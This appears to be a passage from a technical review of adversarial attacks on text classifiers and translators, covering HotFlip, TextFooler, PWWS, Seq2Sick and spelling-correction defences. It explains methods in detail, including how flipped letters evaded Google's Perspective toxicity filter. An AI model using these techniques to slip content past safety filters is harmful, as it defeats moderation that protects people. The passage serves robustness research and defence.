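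Character-level models are vulnerable because they compute a vector for any string of characters, including non-words. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the words whose vectors were closest to those of some altered words. The nearest neighbours of "taln", made from "talk", were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". For "pas!t", made from "past", they included "pasturing" and "pastor". In each case the original word was not among the five nearest.

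To test whether the changes also misled people, the researchers took 600 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them. At least three paid online workers labelled each story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their edits rarely change the meaning of a sentence, but the workers' accuracy measures only whether people can still label the stories correctly. A reader can recognise a sports story from its other words even if one word is unreadable. The test does show that the classifier's errors were not due to the stories becoming ambiguous.

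### Training on the flips

Because HotFlip is fast, the researchers could generate altered stories during training and train the model on them. To save more time, they made all the flips at once after a single backward pass, changing 20% of the characters. They compared this with training that added noise to the character vectors and training that changed characters at random.

| Training | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success rate |
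|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise added to letter vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training gave the lowest attack success rate and the fewest errors on ordinary stories. Training on random letter changes hardly helped against flips chosen by gradient. Even the best model failed on more than two thirds of the attacked stories, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call unacceptable. They attribute this mainly to the test using beam search, a stronger attack than the one used in training, which makes all its flips at once. The test also allowed only flips, so it did not measure robustness to insertions and deletions.

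### Why so few word swaps worked

The same calculation works for whole words if each word has its own entry in the one-hot vector. But a word-level flip can easily change the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not allow swaps of very common words such as "the", or swaps between forms of the same word, because these often make a sentence ungrammatical.

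Under these constraints, the attack on a film-review classifier produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. A letter can become almost any other character as long as the result is not a word. Few words have a replacement that meets all the conditions, though, and a close replacement often has little effect on the prediction. In two of the published examples, the attack caused the classifier to label a negative review positive by strengthening a word of praise. One reviewer had written that "Enigma" was a good name for an obtuse film, and the attack changed "good" to "terrific", though the review is still negative to a human reader.

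Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that word swaps were a smaller threat than character edits. This holds under their constraints, but a looser definition of a synonym would have given the attack many more words to try. Researchers later reused the gradient estimate on large language models, as *GlitchMiner* (2024) recounts, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses it.

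### A network that imitates HotFlip

HotFlip needs the model's gradients and starts its search from scratch on each text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to predict HotFlip's choices, a technique known as distillation. They trained their own toxic-comment classifier on remarks from Wikipedia discussions, then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each flip. From these records, the second network learned to predict the position of the letter to change and the character to put there.

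The best version of the imitation needed 5.05 flips on average to change the classifier's decision, compared with 4.6 for HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Random flipping needed 56. Per comment, the imitation was 19 times faster than HotFlip with the smaller beam and 39 times faster than with the larger one.

Because the gradient estimate contains errors, Gil and colleagues also built a search that used it only to shortlist flips. The search then ran the classifier on each shortlisted flip and kept the ones that worked best. It needed only 3.2 flips per comment but took almost three times as long as HotFlip with a beam of 10. They trained the best imitation network on the results of this search.

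Once trained, the imitation network needs no gradients, so it also works as a black-box attack. Gil and colleagues tried it on Google's Perspective, an online service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They flipped characters in 136 toxic comments, five on average, until their own classifier no longer rated the comments toxic, and then submitted them to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. In 42% of cases, the score dropped from the toxic range (above 0.7) to the uncertain or non-toxic range. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in one comment lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22.

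Five readers then judged each sentence in a mixture of toxic, harmless and altered sentences, and no reader saw both versions of the same sentence. They rated 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a slightly weaker version of the network than the one used against Perspective. As with the news stories, the readers were asked to label the sentences, not to judge whether the meaning was the same.

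### Removing or inserting a word in a translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou extended the method to machine translators because some mistranslations are much worse than others. They cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the man who had posted it. The system had confused the Arabic word with another that differed by a single character.

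They used a charCNN translator like the one described above on TED talks in French, German and Czech, and added swaps of neighbouring letters to the list of edits. When they changed every word once, choosing edits by gradient gave little advantage over choosing them at random. Flips chosen by gradient lowered the French BLEU score to 4.27, and random flips lowered it to 6.98. For German, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones (4.74 compared with 4.94). Both chosen and random edits ruin the translation, so the researchers argued that changing every word is a poor way to compare attacks.

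They proposed two attacks with narrower goals, which differ from HotFlip only in the loss that the edits should raise or lower:

- A **controlled** attack removes a chosen word from the translation. It raises the model's loss on that word and ignores the rest of the output.
- A **targeted** attack replaces the chosen word with another. It lowers the loss on the new word, so that the model becomes more likely to produce it.

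An attack that turns the whole translation into gibberish also removes the chosen word, so the researchers needed a stricter measure of success. They created a perfect result by taking the original translation and replacing only the chosen word, either with a marker for an unknown word or with the new word. They then computed the BLEU scores of the perfect result and the actual result against the original translation. The attack succeeds if the actual score divided by the perfect one reaches a threshold that the researchers set.

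In the controlled attack on French, using the gradient to choose edits reduced the average number of character changes per successful removal to 1.9, compared with 7.7 for random edits. It also reduced the number of queries from about 8,900 to 2,300, but both attacks ran for about equally long because sorting the gradients took time. Targeted attacks were much harder. They usually aimed for the word that the model ranked second most likely at that point. When they aimed for the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

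In one German sentence, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation called the man a psychopath instead of a therapist. A reader can still work out the German word. In another, the attack replaced "Wettbewerb" (competition) with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and the translation had "throwaway planet" instead of "competition". No reader could recover the original word from that string, so the result is not an adversarial example in the sense used here. The attack could change up to 20% of the characters in the text, with no limit on how many were in one word.

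The researchers also retrained the translator on errors chosen by gradient. This took about three times as long as ordinary training. They compared it with the mixture of errors that Belinkov and Bisk had used. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Errors in the training data | Clean text | Natural errors | Keyboard | Fully random | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 5.36 |
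| Fully random, keyboard and natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 7.08 |
| Chosen by gradient | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 31.94 |
| Chosen by gradient, fully random and natural | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 30.01 |

Training on gradient-chosen errors gave some protection against natural errors that the model had never seen, and had almost no effect on its performance on clean text. The score of 7.08 for the model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture probably makes it look weaker than it is, because the researchers attacked it on text that already contained typing errors. They used clean text to attack the model that had no training on errors and the two models trained on gradient-chosen errors.

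### Correcting the spelling first

A developer could correct the text before it reaches the classifier instead of changing the classifier. Google's spelling checker recovered little of the lost translation quality in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, but Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a corrector for this purpose in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*.

Pruthi and colleagues tested it mainly with BERT, a language model they had adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT reads fragments of words, and changing one letter can alter how many fragments a word has, so HotFlip's letter-by-letter gradients do not apply. Instead, they tried every permitted edit until one changed the prediction. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace a letter, but could not change a word's first or last letter, common words, or words of fewer than four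 letters. For two edits, the attack kept the most harmful single edit and searched for another.

A single edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. A simpler network that looks up whole words fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. Such a network treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so the attacker has few different inputs to try. BERT splits each misspelling into a different set of fragments.

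The corrector is a recurrent network that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order. It reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct word at each position. Its vocabulary is 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words outside it: leaving the word unchanged, using a second corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing the word with "a", which carries no sentiment.

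| Defence for BERT | Words restored wrongly | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Open-source spelling checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector, second vocabulary | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
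| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped, because the models did not generalise to misspellings of new words. The corrector restored most of the accuracy, but the version that restored the most words did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with what they call sensitivity. They altered one word of a sentence in every permitted way, ran all the versions through the corrector, and counted how many different inputs reached the classifier. Fewer different inputs give the attacker fewer chances. For BERT, the number of different inputs was 30.3% of the number of alterations when the corrector left unknown words unchanged, 14.7% when it used the second vocabulary, and 11.3% when it replaced unknown words with "a".

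They also checked 50 reviews that the attack had altered successfully and 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was preserved in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed the attacker one edit in every word instead of one or two per sentence, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible variants. Averaged over six classification tasks, the accuracy of BERT with the corrector fell from 78.2% to 35.3%, even though the attack tried only a tiny fraction of the variants.

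Their own defence groups words that a typo could make identical. For example, "at" and "aunt" may share a group because both can become "aut". Before the classifier sees the text, the program replaces every word, misspelled or not, with the most common word in its group. This reduces millions of variants to a few inputs, and a program can check them all. The defence gave a guaranteed average accuracy of 71.3% against every permitted typo. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the words in a group.

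Both defences depend on restricting what the attacker may do. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked them on film reviews with a method that tests candidate positions by querying the model. When the attacker followed five restrictions drawn from earlier work, the attack success rate was 70.34% against the corrector and 0.96% against the grouped words. Without the restrictions it was 100% against both, with an average of 1.28 edits per review against the corrector. Dropping only the restriction that limited edits to lowercase English letters raised the success rate against the grouped words to 98.09%.

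The guarantee covers only the typos that Jones and colleagues listed, so these results do not contradict it. The restrictions were meant to keep every word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a classifier's input can lose a word and still keep its overall meaning, which would make the restrictions stricter than necessary. Readers can usually understand a word with a stray space or punctuation mark inside it, so an attacker has little reason to avoid inserting them.

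Provable robustness to character edits is still limited. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained classifiers on AG News and proved that 38.80% of the test stories would keep their correct label after any single character insertion, deletion or replacement. For two edits, the share was 13.93%.

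## Measuring meaning on both sides of a translation

Changing a few letters in a sports story doesn't change its topic, so an attack on a classifier normally leaves the correct label unchanged. In translation, an edit that changes the source's meaning, such as replacing "sieht" ("sees") with "zieht" ("pulls"), also changes the correct translation.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test for attacks on models that turn one string of text into another, such as translators and summarizers. An adversarial edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Earlier studies of attacks on translators, including those by Belinkov and Bisk and by Ebrahimi and colleagues, had mostly measured only the damage to the output.

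### The rule for success

The test needs two similarity scores, each between 0 and 1. The source similarity s_src(x, x̂) compares the original sentence x with the altered sentence x̂. The target similarity s_tgt compares a translation with the human reference y, once for the model's translation of the original sentence (y_M) and once for its translation of the altered one (ŷ_M). The relative loss in the target score is

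d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or 0 if the translation did not get worse. The success of the attack is the sum of source similarity and relative loss:

S = s_src(x, x̂) + d_tgt

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means it destroyed more of the meaning in the translation than in the source. An attack that changes nothing scores 1 + 0, and one that replaces the source with an unrelated sentence scores about 0 + 1, so neither succeeds.

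Here is the calculation for two attacks on "Er sieht das Auto" (he sees the car). All the scores are invented.

| | Letter swap | Different verb |
|---|---|---|
| Altered source | Er sihet das Auto | Er kauft das Auto (he buys the car) |
| Source similarity | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Translation score before the attack | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Translation score after the attack | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Relative loss | 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40 |
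| S | 1.25 (success) | 0.90 (failure) |

The translation scores alone would make the two attacks look equally strong.

Dividing the drop in score by the original score makes results comparable across languages. Translations from French usually score higher than translations from Czech, so they can lose more points. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both count as a loss of 0.25.

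Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and relative loss separately, and using their sum only when a single number is needed. Other tasks need different scores. For example, if an attack tries to insert a keyword into the output, the target score would depend on whether the keyword appears there, and the source score on whether the input lacks a translation of it.

### Which automatic score agrees with readers

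The rule works with any measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard and wrote a six-point scale for it. A pair of sentences scores 0 if the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless, 3 if the key information is the same but the details differ, 4 if the meaning is equal but some expressions are unnatural, and 5 if the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed.

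Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers tested three automatic scores against them. BLEU counts only exact word matches. METEOR also matches words with the same stem, synonyms and paraphrases, but needs resources for each language. chrF compares short runs of characters, so two forms of the same verb get partial credit.

The raters judged 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, with one, two or three words changed. They also judged 1,200 pairs of English translations and references, 300 of which came from unaltered sources. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives the correlation of each score with the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement.

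| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF agreed best with the raters in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. The agreement is moderate. A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

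The researchers report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. A score above 78 does not guarantee that a pair has kept its meaning, because changing one letter can produce a different word while leaving nearly all the character runs in place.

### Near neighbours and swapped letters

Michel and colleagues then used the framework to compare three versions of one white-box attack. As in HotFlip, the attack uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would do the most harm, but it replaces whole words. It looks for the change that makes the translator most likely to get the next word of the reference wrong, assuming that all the previous words were right. It replaces three words per sentence. The versions differ in which replacements they allow:

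- **Unconstrained:** any word in the translator's vocabulary.
- **Near neighbours (kNN):** one of the 10 words whose vectors in the translator are closest to the original word's vector.
- **Letter swaps (CharSwap):** the same word with two neighbouring letters inside it exchanged, provided that the result is not in the vocabulary. If no swap works, the attack repeats the last letter until the word is unknown.

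For the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?), the unconstrained attack replaced the first word with "construisant" (building), the near-neighbour attack with "interrogez" (interrogate), and the letter-swap attack with "Puorquoi". "Interrogez" is related to asking questions, but it makes the sentence meaningless. The near-neighbour attack used word vectors learned in training the translator, with no step like counter-fitting to bring synonyms together.

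The researchers attacked recurrent networks and transformers that read either whole words or word fragments, using talks in French, German and Czech. The table shows the results for the recurrent network that reads whole French words. The scores run from 0 to 100, so the threshold for success is 100. The last column adds the other two.

| Attack | Source chrF | Relative loss in target chrF | Sum |
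|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Near neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Letter swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

Both constraints kept the source closer to the original. Restricting replacements to near neighbours also removed much of the attack's strength, while letter swaps did nearly as much damage as the unconstrained attack. The other combinations of model and language follow a similar pattern. The average sum exceeds 100 for letter swaps in all 12 combinations, for unconstrained replacements in one, and for near neighbours in none.

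Letter swaps especially harm translators that take whole words as input, because these models represent every unknown word the same way. In French, the loss was 23.60 for the whole-word recurrent network and 19.75 for the version that splits words into fragments. Near-neighbour substitutions did more damage to the whole-word transformers than to the recurrent networks, with a loss of 18.59 in French.

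chrF favours letter swaps, because a word with two letters exchanged still shares many character sequences with the original. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this and report that METEOR gives near neighbours the higher source similarity in Czech and German, though not in French. chrF's correlation with the raters' scores was also lowest for letter swaps, at 0.383 compared with about 0.6 for the other two attacks. The ranking is still plausible, because "Puorquoi" is easier to understand than "interrogez" in that sentence, but the size of the gap depends on the metric.

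The automatic rule can go wrong, as one published example shows. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader can still read the month, but the translation omits it, yet the rule counts the attack as a failure. The source chrF was only 54.46 because two misspellings are a large part of a short sentence. The relative loss was 0, probably because the reference began with "This is".

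### Training on altered sentences

Michel and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They trained the whole-word recurrent translator on altered sentences paired with the original translations, using either unconstrained replacements or letter swaps. In one setting it saw only altered sentences, and in the other the original and the altered version counted equally. These are the results for French:

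| Training | chrF on clean text | Relative loss under letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained, altered only | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Letter swaps, altered only | 55.60 | 15.72 |
| Unconstrained, half and half | 55.55 | 24.92 |
| Letter swaps, half and half | 55.88 | 16.08 |

Training only on unconstrained replacements lowered quality on clean text by 2.3 points in French and by about 3 in German and Czech. The researchers attribute this drop to training examples whose translation no longer matches the source. Training on letter swaps had little effect on clean text and reduced the loss under attack by a third, while unconstrained training gave no protection. The researchers report robustness only against letter swaps, so the experiment does not show whether the training helps with other edits.

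### Changing every word, or planting a keyword

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, had set a different goal, which concerns the output alone. They considered it too easy to change a translation somewhere, since the change might affect only a word such as "the". Their white-box attack has two versions:

- The **non-overlapping** attack succeeds if the new output has a different word from the original output at every position.
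- The **targeted keyword** attack succeeds if all the words the attacker has chosen appear somewhere in the output.

One keyword can change the meaning of a translation. For example, if "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps) in a German translation about a policeman helping protesters, he arrests them instead.

Whereas HotFlip picks one edit at a time, this attack shifts the vectors of all the input words together. It minimises a loss for missing the goal plus two penalties. The first is for the size of each word's shift, in a form that leaves most words unchanged. The second is for vectors that are far from any real word. At every step, the attack moves each vector back to that of a real word. When the researchers moved the vectors freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end, all 100 attempts to plant keywords in summaries failed.

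The researchers attacked an English-to-German translator with 500 image captions that averaged 11.5 words. The BLEU scores in the table compare the altered English captions with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Success rate | BLEU of altered source | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 89.4% | 0.349 | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 0.705 | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 0.303 | 4.0 |
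| Three keywords | 69.6% | 0.205 | 5.3 |

Planting three keywords therefore required changing almost half the words of an average caption. The success rates include captions whose meaning changed completely. For example, to plant "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), the attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", so this attack would fail a test that requires the keyword's translation to be absent from the source.

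An attack can also meet the non-overlapping goal without causing an error in meaning. If a translator changed its output from "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) to "Da ist ein Kind im Wasser" (there is a child in the water), every position would hold a different word.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether their edits preserved meaning, but only for summarization. They ran 500 altered news sentences through a commercial sentiment classifier, found that the sentiment differed from the original in 2.2% of cases, and took this as evidence that the edits preserve meaning. Sentiment is a coarse measure of meaning, though, because two reports of unrelated events can have the same sentiment. One of their altered sentences has "cops cops respiratory infection" where the original had President Yeltsin "nursing a respiratory infection".

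### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on translators use parts of this framework, but the 2026 attacks do not apply its success rule. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, treat translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. They report beating earlier attacks by up to 0.64 in relative loss of BLEU and 0.62 in relative loss of chrF. These figures measure only the damage to the translation, so a reader also needs a source similarity score to know how much of that damage comes from translator error.

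*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that tries to make speech translators produce a chosen meaning. To set the threshold for success, the researchers used ChatGPT to rephrase each target sentence in six ways, measured each version's similarity to the original, and took the lowest score. This tests the output better than a keyword search, since a sentence can contain the keyword and mean something else, but it does not measure the input's meaning.

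Two attacks from 2026 are instead meant to produce harder test sentences, because the best translators now score almost equally well on the standard ones. The new sentences don't have to keep the meaning of the originals. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) uses gradients to replace fragments of a text until a model predicts that it will be hard to translate, then replaces more fragments until it reads fluently. For example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

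The researchers score each translation against the altered sentence, without a human reference. This avoids the problem of "sieht" and "zieht", because a translator gets credit for translating the altered sentence correctly. But the scores before and after the edit are now for translations of two different sentences, so a lower score does not show that a small edit broke a good translation. Averaged over three translators and five languages, the estimated quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

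Human raters saw a smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of the translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. Their rating of the English texts' grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Some of the altered texts, such as one in which medical methods "will not mince to people", have no clear correct translation.

Zogaj and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite sentences so that they are harder to translate, and asked it to preserve the meaning. During training, a rewrite earned a small reward if the cosine similarity between its sentence vector and the original's was at least 0.70, and a small penalty otherwise. With the weights they used, meeting that threshold raised the total reward by 0.8 points, while making the sentence harder to translate could add up to 2. An earlier version gave more reward for closer similarity, but the model then made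 only minimal edits. They write that faithfulness to the original was not an explicit objective.

Ten native German speakers rated the translations of the rewrites at 41.29 out of 100, compared with 56.51 for the translations of the originals. They also rated the grammar and naturalness of the English, but not whether a rewrite meant the same as its original. In one published example, an "attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became a "shot at slumming it with the common folk", which changed the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to joining them.

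## Synonym swaps: the genetic attack and TextFooler

HotFlip's strict conditions on synonyms left it few words to swap. Three later black-box attacks allowed more swaps per text and chose replacements from lists of near-synonyms.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to search for synonym swaps that fool a classifier. The algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the text, combines the better ones into new copies, and makes random changes to those. A copy's fitness is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label.

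The basic move changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors, and discard any that are farther away than a set distance.
3. Score how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, using a language model trained on a billion words of text, and keep the best four.
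4. Try these in the text and keep the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The attack makes this move 60 times on the original text to create the first generation. If the fittest candidate gets the wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, that candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, along with 59 children. Each child has two parents, and fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. The child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then the attack changes one more word. The search stops after 20 generations.

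If one parent has "horrific acting and a terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting and a horrifying plot", a child has one chance in four of inheriting both swaps. The search can therefore combine changes it found separately.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language-model filter ruled out 65% of the candidate words on average.

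Alzantot and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One was a recurrent network that labelled film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy. The other, a textual entailment model, read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. It was 83% accurate on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in a hypothesis, and it did not change the premise.

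| Task | Texts attacked | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 97% | 14.7% |
| Film reviews, one candidate instead of a population | 1,000 | 52% | 19% |
| Entailment | 500 | 70% | 23% |

The middle row gives the results of applying the basic move repeatedly to a single text. Using a population of texts instead nearly doubled the success rate and required fewer changes. Entailment was harder to attack because hypotheses average only nine words, so the 25% limit on changes allows two swaps. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for a hypothesis.

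In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors", "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%. The new review is just as hostile, though "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is no longer good English.

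The researchers showed 100 of the altered reviews to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was positive or negative. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. They did not label the unaltered reviews, so the study does not show how many of the mismatches the attack caused. HotFlip's test had included that comparison.

The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals, rating the difference 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues consider this a small difference, but it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The rating is consistent with the label results only if readers noticed a fair amount of change that did not affect the labels they chose.

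### Synonyms from a dictionary

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, the dictionary Dalvi and colleagues' spammer had used in 2004. WordNet groups words by meaning, which keeps antonyms out, but a word with several meanings belongs to several groups. PWWS has no language model to remove synonyms for the wrong meaning. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, using the most frequent name that never occurs in training texts of the original text's class.

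For each word, PWWS tries all the synonyms and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Call that drop ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The two numbers together set the order in which PWWS makes the swaps:

priority of word i = (e^Sᵢ / Σ e^Sₖ) × ΔPᵢ

The fraction turns the saliencies into weights that sum to 1. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. ΔP can vary by a much larger factor, so it probably decides most of the order. PWWS then swaps words in that order until the label changes.

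On IMDB reviews, PWWS cut one network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Ordering the words by saliency alone cut accuracy almost as far, to 9.64%, but required replacing 14.38% of them. PWWS was less effective on news stories with four possible topics, where it lowered a similar network's accuracy from 90.56% to 56.72% even though it replaced 16.76% of the words.

Six paid online workers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. For the reviews that had fooled this first network, they correctly labelled 98% of the originals and 93% of the altered versions. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified each text. The originals averaged 1.80 and the altered reviews 2.50, so the changes made readers somewhat more suspicious.

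In one published example, PWWS changed a single item in a scathing review. The review contained the words "i gave this movie 1/10", and PWWS replaced "1/10" with "7", probably through its rule for names. The classifier switched from negative to positive with 89.77% confidence. A reader would still call the review negative because of everything else in it, but the swap changed its meaning by replacing the reviewer's score with a much better one.

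*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still uses this method. It takes synonyms from WordNet and swaps words one at a time until the prediction flips, but finds the important words with a separate explanation tool.

### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, dropped the genetic attack's population and attacked the words one by one, starting with those that most affect the classifier's prediction. Their attack, TextFooler, has five steps.

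**Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls. With X for the text, Y for its label and F for the classifier's score, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting the word changes the prediction to another label, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's score to the word's importance. For example, if deleting a word lowers the score for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40 and raises "positive" from 0.05 to 0.60, its importance is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler then drops very common words such as "the" from the ranking, because swapping them would ruin the grammar.

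TextFooler collects synonyms for the most important word by taking up to 50 of the nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, if their cosine similarity to the original word is above a minimum.

**Check the part of speech.** It keeps only candidates of the same part of speech as the original word.

TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the result is to the earlier version. It drops candidates that fall below a minimum similarity.

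TextFooler sends the remaining versions of the sentence to the classifier. If any of them change the prediction, it picks the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers the correct label's score, if any swap lowers it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Jin and colleagues attacked a recurrent network using film reviews, one of which reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They published the original and the finished version, which differs in three of the twelve words. The scores and rejected candidates below are invented to show how the attack could have produced that version.

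Suppose the classifier gives the sentence a score of 0.95 for "negative". Deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.60, deleting "totally" to 0.78, and deleting "situations" to 0.85. Deleting any other word lowers it less. The importance scores are therefore 0.35, 0.17 and 0.10, and TextFooler tries to replace the words in that order.

| Word | Candidates that pass both checks, with the score for "negative" after the swap | Choice |
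|---|---|---|
| contrived | engineered 0.80, artificial 0.88 | engineered |
| totally | fully 0.62, completely 0.74 | fully |
| situations | circumstances 0.46, predicaments 0.41, cases 0.55 | circumstances |

The part-of-speech check would already have removed a candidate such as "contrive". In the first two rows no candidate brings the score below 0.5, so the attack picks the one with the lowest score. In the last row two candidates do. "Predicaments" lowers the score more, but the attack picks "circumstances" if it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result is the sentence that Jin and colleagues published: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it does not try to replace "impossibly".

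A reader would still label this sentence negative, mainly because of "estranged from reality", but it has lost some of its meaning. "Contrived" is a standard complaint about a plot, and "engineered" is a much weaker one.

### Thresholds in the paper and in the code

Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, which they say balances variety against closeness of meaning. *TextAttack* (2020) introduced a software library that rebuilds published attacks from shared parts, and its version of TextFooler uses 0.5. According to a comment in the library's code, Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, but their released code and some test results point to 0.5. Morris and colleagues also give 0.5.

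A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between two word vectors, and 0.5 to 60 degrees. Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack's threshold as a cosine similarity of 0.75, or about 41 degrees, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had stated it as a distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so 0.75 is the right conversion if the limit applies to the squared distance.

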